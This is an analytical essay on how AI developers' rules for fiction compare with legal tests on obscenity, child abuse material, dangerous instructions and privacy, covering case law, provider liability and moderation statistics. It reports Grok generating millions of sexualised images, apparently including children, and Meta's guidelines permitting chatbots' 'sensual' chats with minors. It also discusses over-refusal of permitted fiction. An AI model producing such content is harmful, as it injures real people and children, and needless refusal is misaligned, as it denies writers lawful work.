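Fiction can be objectionable because of the events and ideas it depicts, because it injures a real person, or because of what a reader can do with it. When the objection is to what a work depicts, any harm depends on how readers react, for instance by becoming callous or imitating a character. US law strongly protects fiction against this objection, and the obscenity exception covers only sexual material. *Stevens* and *Brown* therefore offer little support for banning a story because it is violent.

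A work can harm a real person through the way it is made, as in *Ferber*, or by identifying someone. Volokh's examples include a newspaper that names a witness, whom the criminal can then threaten or kill, and a website that lists the home addresses of abortion providers. Naming people is not always unlawful. In 1982 the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit based partly on publishing the names of people who had broken a civil rights boycott. But calling a text fiction does little to protect the person it names. A story that combines a real neighbour's address with a call to attack them is about as dangerous as a leaflet with the same content.

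Whether fiction is of practical use for causing harm depends on particular passages. The *Miller* rule of judging a work as a whole makes no sense for a set of instructions, which works equally well however good the rest of the book is. But the solution can also be much narrower than a ban, because a writer or a model can remove the dangerous details and keep the scene.

### Three stories

If a novelist wants a chapter in which soldiers massacre a village, narrated by one of the killers, the model should write it. The chapter may be horrifying, but only in what it depicts, and a rule that excluded it would also exclude much of Homer. The answer could change if the novelist named a living veteran as the murderer, because readers might believe the accusation. If the chapter also contained sexual violence against a child, the developer would have to apply its separate rule on that subject, and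 *Brown* would not help.

A story narrated by a recruiter for a violent racist movement is a harder case. The recruiter has to be persuasive, or readers won't understand why anyone joins. In US law, even sincere advocacy of violence is protected unless it meets the *Brandenburg* test for incitement, so a character's advocacy is normally protected too. But someone could copy a good recruitment speech out of the story and use it to recruit real people, just as they could copy and use a working instruction.

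Unlike a recipe, which works whatever its reader believes, a recruiter's speech has an effect only if it persuades someone, who remains free to reject it. That is a good reason to let the model write the speech, but some risk remains. The model can reduce it by tying the speech to the plot and aiming it at the weaknesses of a particular listener. It should be more cautious if the user wants a self-contained appeal to the public that promotes a real organisation or calls for attacks on real people. Distinguishing depiction from use in such cases is a matter of judgment.

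A thriller whose villain builds a bomb in a rented garage is an easier case in principle. Volokh groups novels that include working details "for the sake of realism" with manuals, because both can help a criminal in the same way. Under *Rice*, the novelist would probably not be liable, since nothing suggests they intended to help bombers. The model can still write the villain's fear, the smell of the garage and the neighbour who knocks at the wrong moment, while leaving out the materials, quantities and steps that would make the method work.

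The loss of realism is worth accepting for a bomb or a poison, but not for every crime. A scene in which a burglar picks an ordinary lock can be fairly accurate, because the possible harm is limited and instructions are easy to find. For the most dangerous methods, the model should leave out the working details even if the user says accuracy is essential to the book. The omission would do the book little harm, since few thriller readers could tell whether a bomb would work.

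## Which tests do AI companies' own rules use, and does the case law bind them?

OpenAI's rules would also keep the bomb's materials and quantities out of the thriller. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec barred detailed steps for dangerous or illegal activities regardless of context, so a novelist would get the same answer as a historian. Other clauses in the same document depend heavily on context. Most developers mix tests in this way, as the laws of England and Canada do, and rarely explain why a clause uses one test rather than another.

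### OpenAI's three categories

The October 2025 Spec divided disallowed content into prohibited, restricted and sensitive content. The main clauses that affect fiction correspond roughly to the legal tests:

| Content | Category | What triggers the rule | Exceptions | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Prohibited | The subject, "whether fictional or real" | Non-graphic educational discussion, including personal accounts of harm | Subject-matter rule |
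| Dangerous instructions | Restricted | Detailed steps that someone could follow | Limited changes to text the user supplies | Practical use, as in *Rice* |
| Private information | Restricted | A link to a real person | Limited changes to text the user supplies | Provenance test, loosely |
| Erotica and extreme gore | Sensitive | Explicit content | Scientific, historical, news, artistic and similar contexts, and changes to the user's own text | Obscenity test, loosely |

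The clause on minors depends almost entirely on subject matter, regardless of the work's merit, its audience or whether a real child is involved. The exception for education requires a factual tone, so a survivor can discuss a rape with the model in plain terms. But the model would probably refuse to help the survivor write a graphic chapter of a memoir, even if the book's serious value would protect it under *Miller*.

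The ban still allows stories about abuse. In OpenAI's own example, a user asks for a story about a pupil's sexual relationship with a teacher. The model should refuse to write the sexual content, but it may offer a story about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences, without sexual detail. A novelist can therefore get help with most of a book about abuse. But the clause doesn't define "sexual content", so the model has to decide whether a first kiss between two sixteen-year-olds counts.

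OpenAI's rule on text that users supply is harder to justify. The model may translate or summarise most restricted and sensitive material that a user pastes in, because the user already has it and the extra risk is small. That argument applies equally to a translator who pastes in a difficult page of *Lolita*, but OpenAI makes no such exception for sexual content about minors. The reasoning in *Ferber* does not justify the difference, because translating a novel does not add to a real child's injury. A better justification is that an exception would be easy to abuse, since the model cannot distinguish an excerpt of a published novel from text written by another chatbot.

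The clause on erotica and gore resembles the value part of *Miller*. But a prosecutor has to prove that a work is obscene, while OpenAI's model is supposed to refuse unless the context justifies the content. Asking for fiction is not enough. If a user wants a steamy story about two adults on a train, the model should write one without explicit detail. OpenAI doesn't explain how much more artistic the request would have to be to justify explicit detail.

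By putting gore and erotica in one clause, OpenAI also avoided the imbalance between sex and violence that Justice Breyer complained about in *Brown*.

The Spec is least clear about the recruiter from the previous section. A separate rule forbids content that praises or aids violent extremism but allows critical, discouraging or factual discussion. OpenAI's example is a recruitment pamphlet for a terrorist group, which the model must refuse to write even with a disclaimer. The Fourth Circuit took a similar view of the notices in the murder manual. The rule doesn't mention fiction, and a character's persuasive speech in a novel is neither a pamphlet nor a factual discussion.

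OpenAI also considers intent, but it looks at the user's, whereas the court in *Rice* looked at the publisher's. Under its rules, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who just asks for it, but refuse if the person says they want to build one. The refusal protects hardly anyone, since the formula is in school textbooks, but OpenAI's reason is that helping would implicitly endorse the crime. The model should also not ask about a user's intentions to decide whether to refuse, presumably because anyone can lie.

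### The 2026 edition, teenagers and adult content

OpenAI replaced this text on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new edition is organised around five values because more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. The values are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, adds that the company dropped most of its style rules.

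In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two editions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. He reports that the "red-line principles" are unchanged, including the commitment that nobody should ever use the models to facilitate child abuse, such as by creating CSAM. OpenAI now puts more emphasis on privacy and breaches of the law when it explains what its top-level rules are for. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so teach a model little about difficult cases. This is a serious weakness for fiction, since almost everyone agrees about the easy cases.

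Other rules depend on the reader's age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model takes extra care with romantic or sexualised roleplay and with graphic content. American law similarly lets states keep some sexual material from minors that adults have a right to see. A shop assistant can look at a customer or ask for identification, but OpenAI relies largely on software that predicts a user's age. When the software is unsure, the user gets the teenage version, and an adult has to prove their age to get the adult one.

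*OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August 2026, with tighter limits on explicit and graphic content. The rules may be less strict in practice than as written. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, found that the promised protections did not work as OpenAI had described.

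OpenAI has struggled to relax its rules for adults. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that the company would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The company delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Advisers worried about unhealthy emotional attachments, and the age-prediction software misclassified about one user in ten. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

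When the engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced scenarios involving illegal acts, and these were hard to filter out. Even if a rule clearly separates lawful erotica from unlawful material, a model trained to write the lawful kind may also learn to write some of the unlawful kind. This gives a developer a practical reason to refuse more than its principles require, though the reason should weaken as training improves.

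### Anthropic's few fixed points

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 has seven hard constraints, which no user or business customer can unlock. Most concern catastrophes such as biological weapons and attacks on power grids. Only the ban on generating CSAM concerns a kind of content that might come up in an ordinary request for a picture or story. Claude should not weigh these constraints against anything else, and should keep to them even when it cannot immediately answer a clever argument for an exception.

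The hard constraints in Anthropic's constitution apply only in "flagrant cases", where Claude knows it would be doing something forbidden or thinks it quite likely. Claude uses judgment in less clear cases. The constitution does not define CSAM, and the usual legal definitions concern images, so it is unclear whether an explicit story about an invented child falls under the hard constraint or under Claude's general duty to avoid harm. Claude should refuse in either case, but the difference matters if a user argues back, because only the hard constraint applies regardless of the user's arguments.

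Anthropic lists "refusing to engage with hypotheticals or with fiction" among the familiar failures of an over-cautious model. When someone asks for a realistic portrayal of a crime, it wants Claude to weigh the value of the creative work against the chance that somebody will use the information to do harm. This is close to a test of practical use, except that it also considers the merit of the work.

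Chief Justice Roberts rejected this kind of weighing in *Stevens* because it would let judges decide, case by case, which speech was valuable enough to keep someone out of prison. His objection is much weaker when a chatbot merely declines to write a page. It still partly applies, because a novelist cannot predict how much value a model will assign to an unfinished book. Anthropic accepts this unpredictability because it expects good judgment to adapt better than rules to unforeseen cases.

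A customer also has to comply with Anthropic's usage policy, a contract separate from the constitution. The version that took effect in September 2025 prohibited sexually explicit content, including erotic chats between adults. A writer whose work seems acceptable under the constitution may therefore still breach the contract.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers publish less about how their models should reason and more about what users may not do. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids content related to child sexual abuse or exploitation, and sexually explicit content, such as material made for pornography or sexual gratification. This purpose test resembles the first condition of the English offence on drawings. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit is substantial.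 These exceptions are broader than the value part of *Miller*, but users cannot rely on them because the company alone decides whether to make one.

Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, refers mainly to the law. It prohibits illegal activity, such as creating child exploitation material and supplying obscene material to minors. Users in Tokyo and London could therefore have different obligations when using the same model. Meta has little power to enforce the policy once someone has downloaded the model.

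The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) of xAI, which develops Grok, bans sexualising children and depicting real people's likenesses pornographically. The second ban is essentially a provenance test, and it protects adults as well as children. xAI included fictional depictions in the ban on CSAM in its instructions for Grok, published in late 2025, but allowed dark and violent sexual fiction about adults. It also told the model that words such as "teenage" do not necessarily mean someone is underage.

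That is literally true, since some teenagers are eighteen or nineteen, but it resolves doubt about a character's age in favour of producing the image. Jurors resolve such doubts in the defendant's favour because a mistake could send an innocent person to prison. A developer that refuses when in doubt risks only an unnecessary refusal, so it has no reason to copy the criminal standard. Grok's rules also did not prevent it from making sexualised pictures of real people, apparently including children, around the start of 2026.

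### Meta's line-drawing by example

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, based on an internal document of more than 200 pages. The document set out which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's products. It mostly used pairs of examples, one acceptable and one not, with short explanations. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

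Meta's document allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to praise a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under thirteen as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed these passages after Reuters asked about them, calling the examples mistaken and inconsistent with its policies. Revised guidance that Business Insider obtained later that year banned romantic roleplay if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one.

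The rules on violent pictures used the same method. They allowed a picture of a man threatening a woman with a chainsaw, but not one of him disembowelling her. This is workable as a rule about how much gore an ordinary viewer should see. It is an appearance test, and a reviewer could apply it to a new picture by deciding which example it looked more like.

The method is respectable. Common-law judges also reason from decided cases, and a pair of close examples can show where a boundary lies better than an abstract word such as "sexualise". But a judge has to explain why the first case came out as it did, and that explanation limits what later courts can take from it. In the passages about children, somebody seems to have looked for the most extreme answer a reviewer might tolerate and recorded everything milder as acceptable. Any plausible reason for protecting children from sexual attention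 would have excluded the milder answers too.

Secrecy made Meta's error last longer. OpenAI, which compares its Spec to a written constitution supplemented by case law, argues that publishing the rules forces the company to make its changes explicit. Outsiders can also object to a published example before a model is trained on it. Publication does not guarantee good examples, as Mowshowitz's criticism shows, but Meta's examples about children probably would not have lasted a week in public.

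### Does the First Amendment limit a company?

The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the amendment did not bind a private non-profit that ran public-access television channels in Manhattan, even though the city had chosen it to run them. OpenAI has a much weaker connection to any government. A novelist therefore has no claim under *Free Speech Coalition* against a company whose model refuses to write about teenagers. A developer could lawfully adopt the ban that Congress enacted in 1996, or a much broader one.

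The Constitution may protect a developer's right to refuse to generate certain content. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), most of the justices reasoned that a social media company expresses itself when it decides which posts to include in a feed. A law that required OpenAI to write erotica would probably face a similar objection. It is less clear whether a model's output counts as anybody's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

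The First Amendment applies to private rules if government officials are actually responsible for them. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and mentioned its power to recommend prosecution. The distributors were technically free to ignore the lists, but the Supreme Court treated the scheme as state censorship. An official who threatened an AI developer over lawful stories would raise the same problem.

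Under American case law, a developer can therefore refuse far more than the law requires, but it cannot permit what a valid criminal law forbids. The October 2025 Spec required models to respect applicable local law. If that law was more restrictive than OpenAI's own rules, models had to tell users what kind of information they were leaving out. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, say that the company's rules are "no substitute for legal requirements".

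### Producer, supplier or accomplice?

*Stanley* does not protect suppliers, so *Anderegg* gives a company little protection. When someone uses an online image generator, the company's computers make each picture and send it to the user. Under section 1466A, that looks more like producing and distributing than possessing. A company that sends an obscene story to a customer is in a similar position under the general obscenity laws. Section 230, which protects websites from many lawsuits over their users' posts, expressly excludes federal obscenity and child exploitation offences.

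A prosecutor would have most trouble proving that the company knew what its model had written. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The justices feared that sellers would stock only books they had read, so the public would lose access to lawful books too. An AI company could make the same argument, because nobody there reads most of what its model writes. But unlike a bookseller, the company sells text that its own model produces, and it can train the model to avoid certain material and check the output automatically. It is uncertain how an American court would weigh these differences.

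*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines a provider's position under German criminal law in detail. Two public prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars independently analysed the same hypothetical cases, then resolved their disagreements. In the basic case, a user downloads a general-purpose model and deliberately makes realistic CSAM with it. The researchers then varied one feature at a time, such as the safeguards or the terms of use.

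One analysis of German criminal law concluded that the user is the main offender, but that the person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting. Only individuals can be guilty of a crime under German law, so the person at risk would be a company's legal representative, an independent developer or a researcher. A prosecutor has to prove intent, not just carelessness, but it can be enough that the provider recognised the risk of the crime and accepted it.

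The provider's safeguards are therefore important evidence. If a provider uses the best moderation available and reduces the risk to a tolerable level, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think a charge of aiding and abetting is unlikely. Missing or outdated safeguards suggest that the provider accepted the risk. For a downloadable model, the relevant moment is the download, since the provider loses control afterwards. For a hosted service, every request is a relevant moment, so the company has to keep its safeguards up to date.

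This standard will rise as better tools become available. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for detecting CSAM, along with guidance for developers. A small company may find it harder to argue that good detection is out of reach.

Terms of use that prohibit CSAM do not protect the provider. The researchers suggest that such a clause could count against the provider, as proof that it foresaw the crime and accepted the risk. The clause does show that the provider foresaw the crime, but it is doubtful proof of acceptance, because a prohibition is at least some evidence that the provider did not accept the crime. A prohibition with no technical safeguards behind it probably proves very little about acceptance either way.

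If a third party modifies a model, liability shifts mainly to whoever changed it last. Advertising a model for nudity makes intent easier to prove. A provider that unknowingly stores a user's illegal pictures is not automatically liable, but must act without delay once it finds out. A provider that knowingly sells users' histories containing CSAM could be guilty of distribution as a main offender. German authorities can also prosecute these offences when they are committed abroad and involve no Germans.

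The study deals with realistic images and hardly touches on fiction. Its one finding about artistic images is that a user in Germany who makes such an image without intending to spread it commits no offence, but the provider still faces some legal risk because it cannot know what the user intends. The user's freedom to make a private drawing therefore does not fully extend to the company that would draw it. Germany reaches this result without anything like *Stanley*, which suggests that the gap between users and suppliers is not just American.

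These are experts' readings of statutes, not court rulings, and they don't carry over directly to the United States. US federal law generally requires an accomplice to intend to help the crime succeed, so a merely indifferent provider would be harder to convict there. The German analysis is most useful for showing how liability affects providers' incentives. A provider can prove that its model refused but not what millions of users intended, and it faces no criminal penalty for refusing a little too often.

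### Can private rules narrow fiction as much as a law?

Companies are legally free to set their own rules, but writers may care more about the effect of those rules. If a few firms supply the tools that most people write with, and all of them refuse the same scenes, those scenes may become rare even though no legislature voted to restrict them. OpenAI expects AI to become "a foundational technology for society, analogous to basic internet infrastructure", and gives this as a reason for having few fixed rules.

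In 1954, under pressure from a Senate inquiry and worried parents, most American comics publishers agreed to a private code. It banned vampires, werewolves and titles containing the word "horror", and required that good always triumph over evil. No law compelled the publishers to follow it, but many wholesalers refused to carry comics without the code's seal, and the leading horror publisher soon cancelled its horror titles. The code lasted in some form until 2011. A state law with the same rules would very probably have been unconstitutional, but nobody could challenge a private code under the First Amendment.

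Commercial motives can restrict fiction more than moral ones. Written erotica about adults is mostly lawful in the United States, and Altman had promised to treat adults as adults. But according to The Next Web, some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for what they considered a "relatively small upside". No court would accept that as a reason for banning a book, but it is enough for a company to restrict its own product.

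In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court treated a company like a government, applying the First Amendment to a company that owned an entire town and had stopped a Jehovah's Witness from handing out leaflets there. Later courts have read the case narrowly, and in 2020 the Ninth Circuit refused to extend it to YouTube, even though the site functioned as a public place for videos. An AI model is even less like a town, because most users want it to write for them rather than let them speak to others.

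The comparison with censorship also overlooks that a criminal law can punish a novelist who works with a pencil, while a model's refusal leaves the novelist free to write the scene, ask a friend or use another model. The Next Web notes that smaller companies already serve the market for AI-generated adult content. The comics code lost much of its power when specialist shops began to sell comics without the seal. Whether private rules are as effective as a law depends mostly on whether writers have alternatives.

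Provider liability could reduce those alternatives. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues advise developers to prefer hosted services to downloadable models, because a host can monitor requests, update its safeguards and shut the service down. That is sensible advice for preventing the abuse of children, but if most developers followed it, writers would have fewer models they could run themselves, and hosts' rules would matter more. A host that also refused lawful fiction about violence or adult sex, out of caution about liability, would then restrict much more than the law does.

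## How does each test fail when a model produces works by the million?

Nearly three years after Meta reported Steven Anderegg, the courts were still deciding whether one charge could go to trial. A model accepts or refuses a request for a scene in seconds, without witnesses and before the scene exists. It applies the same rule to millions of people, so a flaw in that rule affects everyone who makes a similar request.

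### What the figures count

Nobody knows how much AI-generated CSAM exists. The published figures cover what analysts have found or companies have reported, and they vary enormously depending on the unit counted.

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assess images one by one and count those that meet the British legal definition. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that they confirmed 6,310 photorealistic AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Those figures cover only still images. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the 2025 total including videos at 8,029, up 14% from 2024.

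Reports containing such material rose much faster over the same period, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can lead to a single picture or to thousands. The 26,385% increase in videos is also correct, but there were only 13 in 2024. None of these figures is a count of children. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns that some creators make large sets of pictures of the same child.

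NCMEC's US tip line counts reports, most of which come from technology companies. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists 21.3 million reports for 2025, 1.5 million of which had some link to generative AI. But Amazon sent 1.1 million of those after finding suspected CSAM in training data, and they contained nothing that would help investigators find an offender or a victim. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page now puts the AI-related total for 2025 at "more than 400,000", apparently without Amazon's reports, although an earlier version gave 1.5 million.

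More than 182,000 reports concerned people who possessed AI-generated CSAM, made it or tried to. NCMEC's breakdown suggests that most involved users giving files to AI tools, rather than only typing requests into image generators. In about 145,000, users had given an AI tool an existing abuse file, and the report included no text prompt. In another 30,000, they had uploaded a file and typed instructions. Only about 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC could not tell how people had used AI in a further 200,000 reports.

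Companies can detect a known file much more easily than a new picture or story, so these figures probably overstate the share of abuse that starts with an upload. They also contain very little information about fiction, because the IWF figures cover only images and videos, and NCMEC counts abuse through chatbots within a leftover category of about 3,000 reports. Nobody has published a good estimate of how often people ask story-writing models for forbidden stories.

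In the first half of 2026, a British removal service received 420 reports from children who believed someone had faked a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* points out that some of the images may come from ordinary editing software. These reports all concern real children, whom most of the laws in earlier sections already protect.

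### Grok and the failure of a clear rule

In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy for users to edit pictures with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Many asked it to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so for once outsiders could estimate what a model was producing.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok had posted in 11 days. It used an AI tool to sort the sample and checked by hand that anyone the tool had flagged as a child looked clearly under eighteen. From this sample, it estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times looked only at images of women and estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised ones in nine days.

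*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the group's figure as at least 23,000 CSAM images, but the method doesn't support so firm a claim. The estimate depends on about 100 pictures in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The researchers also counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and some of those pictures would not meet the legal definition of CSAM. They did not look at users' prompts, so they could not tell edited photographs from pictures of invented people. The result is still alarming for less than two weeks of one chatbot's output.

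xAI's published policy already banned such pictures. The rule was clear enough, and the company failed to enforce it. Vergnolle cites a report that the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok had two or three members for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. X first restricted image generation on the network to paying users, then said it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. X publicly held users responsible, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X the same January. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*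 (2026).

The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. One report classed the spread of CSAM as a low risk. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in mid-October, and the Commission had not decided its case by early December. Lawsuits against xAI allege that it trained Grok on CSAM and left out standard safeguards.

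Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that generate CSAM, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that providers may sell a system only if it has adequate technical safeguards. A regulator enforcing this ban can ask how well a system prevents abuse in general, which is much easier to answer than whether each of 4.6 million pictures is legal.

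### Guessing an invented person's age

A company that runs an image generator can apply an appearance test to each picture before showing it to anyone, but only after its computers have made the picture. The checking software also has to turn a matter of degree, how old someone looks, into a yes or a no.

When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested age-estimation software in 2024, the better programs were wrong by about three years on average with good photographs. That is accurate enough to distinguish children from much older adults, but it would classify many twenty-year-olds as under eighteen and many sixteen-year-olds as adults.

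Age-estimation software can be checked against a date of birth when a photograph shows a real person. For an invented person, the software can only predict what age most viewers would say, and viewers are likely to disagree most about figures who appear to be in their late teens. The IWF also suspects that some image generators have trouble depicting early adolescence convincingly. If so, a figure may look younger or older than the user requested.

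A developer can leave a safety margin by refusing any sexual picture of someone who might be under twenty-five. Many shops use a similar rule when selling alcohol, but they can check the identification of a customer who looks young, and a fictional character has none. The margin would therefore exclude many pictures of fictional adults. That seems acceptable for pornography, but it would be a serious restriction on a graphic novel about university students.

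A jury that misjudges one drawing does not affect the next trial, but a model that mistakes a certain style of drawing for pictures of children may refuse every artist who works in that style. Random errors matter too. If a model wrongly permits a forbidden picture one time in a hundred, someone who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers accordingly recommends limiting how fast people can make requests and acting against accounts that keep breaking the rules.

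Tests based on how a depiction looks don't work for text. OpenAI offers developers an automatic check for sexual content involving people under eighteen. The check works only on text and has to classify it by what the words describe, so in practice it applies a subject-matter rule.

### Outputs without a history

A provenance test has the opposite weakness, because it permits almost everything that is wholly invented. A newly generated picture has no photographer and no earlier copies for detection tools to match. Unless the training data count as involvement, the test permits the picture, however realistic or extreme it is, and it treats a new story the same way.

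The test is much more useful for material that users supply. Most of the 182,000 reports above involved an uploaded file, and so did much of the Grok scandal. In such cases, the company can refuse without first settling any difficult question about art or obscenity.

Recognising a real person can still be difficult. Mai and colleagues cite a study of requests for fake nude images on the forum 4chan, in which non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. A developer can give a model a list of film stars but can't list every private individual. It is safer to assume that any uploaded photograph of a person shows someone real.

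No such shortcut exists for a face the model has made up. Mai and colleagues note that official guidance does not specify how closely a picture must resemble someone before that person is identifiable. Among millions of invented faces, some will look like a real person by chance. A strict threshold would block many of these accidental likenesses, while a loose one would allow some deliberate ones. Names in stories cause a similar problem, because a model often cannot determine whether a pupil at a named village school is invented.

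It also gets harder to establish where a picture came from once it has left the system that made it. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that reported files had marked only about 11,000. Labels may help by showing that a machine made a picture, but they can't show whether the child in it is real. Jarovsky explains that since 2 December 2026, older generators on the EU market have also had to put machine-readable marks on their output.

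### Obscenity without a jury

Before *Miller*, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed obscenity convictions one at a time. A popular chatbot could receive as many borderline requests in a few minutes as the Court decided cases in six years.

Jurors apply the standards of their own community, but a model has the same training whether it answers someone in Maine, Las Vegas or Osaka. If its developer pays people to rate sample answers, the "community" may be those raters and the staff who wrote their instructions, and nobody chose them to represent the places where users live. A developer could train a different version for each region, but even one US state is too large to have a single taste in fiction.

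The model also rarely has the whole work. A novelist may open a new conversation for each chapter, and chapter nine can look gratuitous to a reader who hasn't seen its consequences in chapter ten. Asking for the full manuscript would sometimes help, but most people who want a story don't have a manuscript. Even if they do, the model can't know whether the new scene will end up in the book.

Showing that a work has a serious purpose can require expert witnesses in court, but a chat user can claim an artistic purpose in one sentence. The claim is often true, but someone who only wants the forbidden material can make it just as easily, so it does little to distinguish them from a user with a real artistic purpose. If the model relied on the claim, more people would make it. Calling something fiction also proves little, since OpenAI has found users uploading CSAM as part of a supposedly fictional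 roleplay.

Good prose is also weaker evidence of purpose when a model writes it. When a human writer has spent years on a novel, its quality suggests that the writer was trying to do more than arouse readers. A model can produce a polished paragraph on any subject in seconds, so the quality of its prose is almost no evidence of why the user wanted it. A model can still assess whether a scene presents the abuse as something to enjoy, but that is only one part of what a *Miller* jury considers.

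### Who is in the story?

A subject-matter rule avoids many of these problems because the request or the text usually contains the facts it depends on. The model has to work out who is in the scene and what is happening to them, but it does not need information about a picture's history or local tastes.

Fiction often gives a character's age indirectly, through a school year or a memory of a public event. A character can be fifteen in one chapter and thirty in another, and a flashback may put both ages in the same paragraph. If a model treats every character of unknown age as a child, it will refuse many love stories about adults. If it treats them all as adults, it will miss characters whose behaviour and surroundings plainly show that they are children.

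The rule can also catch serious writing, especially if a developer enforces it with crude tools. A survivor's statement, a social worker's case notes and a summary of *Ferber* all mention children and sex within a few words of each other. OpenAI's guidance lists blocking keywords related to CSAM as one possible measure. Keyword blocking can stop some people looking for illegal pictures, but it would also stop people trying to describe or prevent abuse.

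A more capable model can read the whole passage and distinguish a courtroom scene from erotica. Some cases would remain difficult, because a good novel about abuse may need to make the reader understand an abuser's desire. A developer that bans all sexual description of children loses some such passages but gains a rule that different readers can apply in the same way.

### An illustration: ten million requests

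Suppose a model receives 10 million creative requests, and one in a thousand breaks the developer's rule. A filter correctly classifies 99% of the permitted requests and 99% of the forbidden ones. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any rule that few requests break.

If 10,000 of 10 million requests are forbidden, a filter that is 99% accurate on both forbidden and permitted requests catches 9,900 of the forbidden ones and misses 100. It also wrongly refuses 99,900 of the 9,990,000 permitted requests, so only about 9% of its 109,800 refusals are correct.

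A clearer rule can change this. If the rule bans "inappropriate content about young people", two careful readers may disagree about a scene in a changing room. Any training examples they label will contain the same disagreements, and it is hard to say what a correct answer would be in those cases. A ban on "sexual description of a character the text presents as under eighteen" leaves less to argue about. If the clearer wording raised the filter's accuracy to 99.9%, wrongful refusals would fall by nine-tenths:

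| Rule and filter | Forbidden requests caught | Forbidden requests missed | Permitted requests refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, 99% accurate | 9,900 | 100 | 99,900 | 9% |
| Clearer rule, 99.9% accurate | 9,990 | 10 | 9,990 | 50% |
| Clearer rule, 99.99% accurate | 9,999 | 1 | 999 | 91% |
| Broader rule covering 1 in 100 requests, 99% accurate | 99,000 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 50% |

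The last row shows why the share of correct refusals is a poor target by itself. The filter is no better than before, but half of its refusals now count as correct because the developer has banned ten times as much fiction. Total refusals have risen from 109,800 to 198,000. A company that reported only the percentage could make a worse rule look like an improvement.

Wrongful refusals would also be concentrated among people whose work resembles forbidden material, such as survivors and crime novelists. Someone who wants a poem about the sea will almost never trigger the filter, but even with an average error rate of 1%, a writer working on a novel about abuse could be refused most days.

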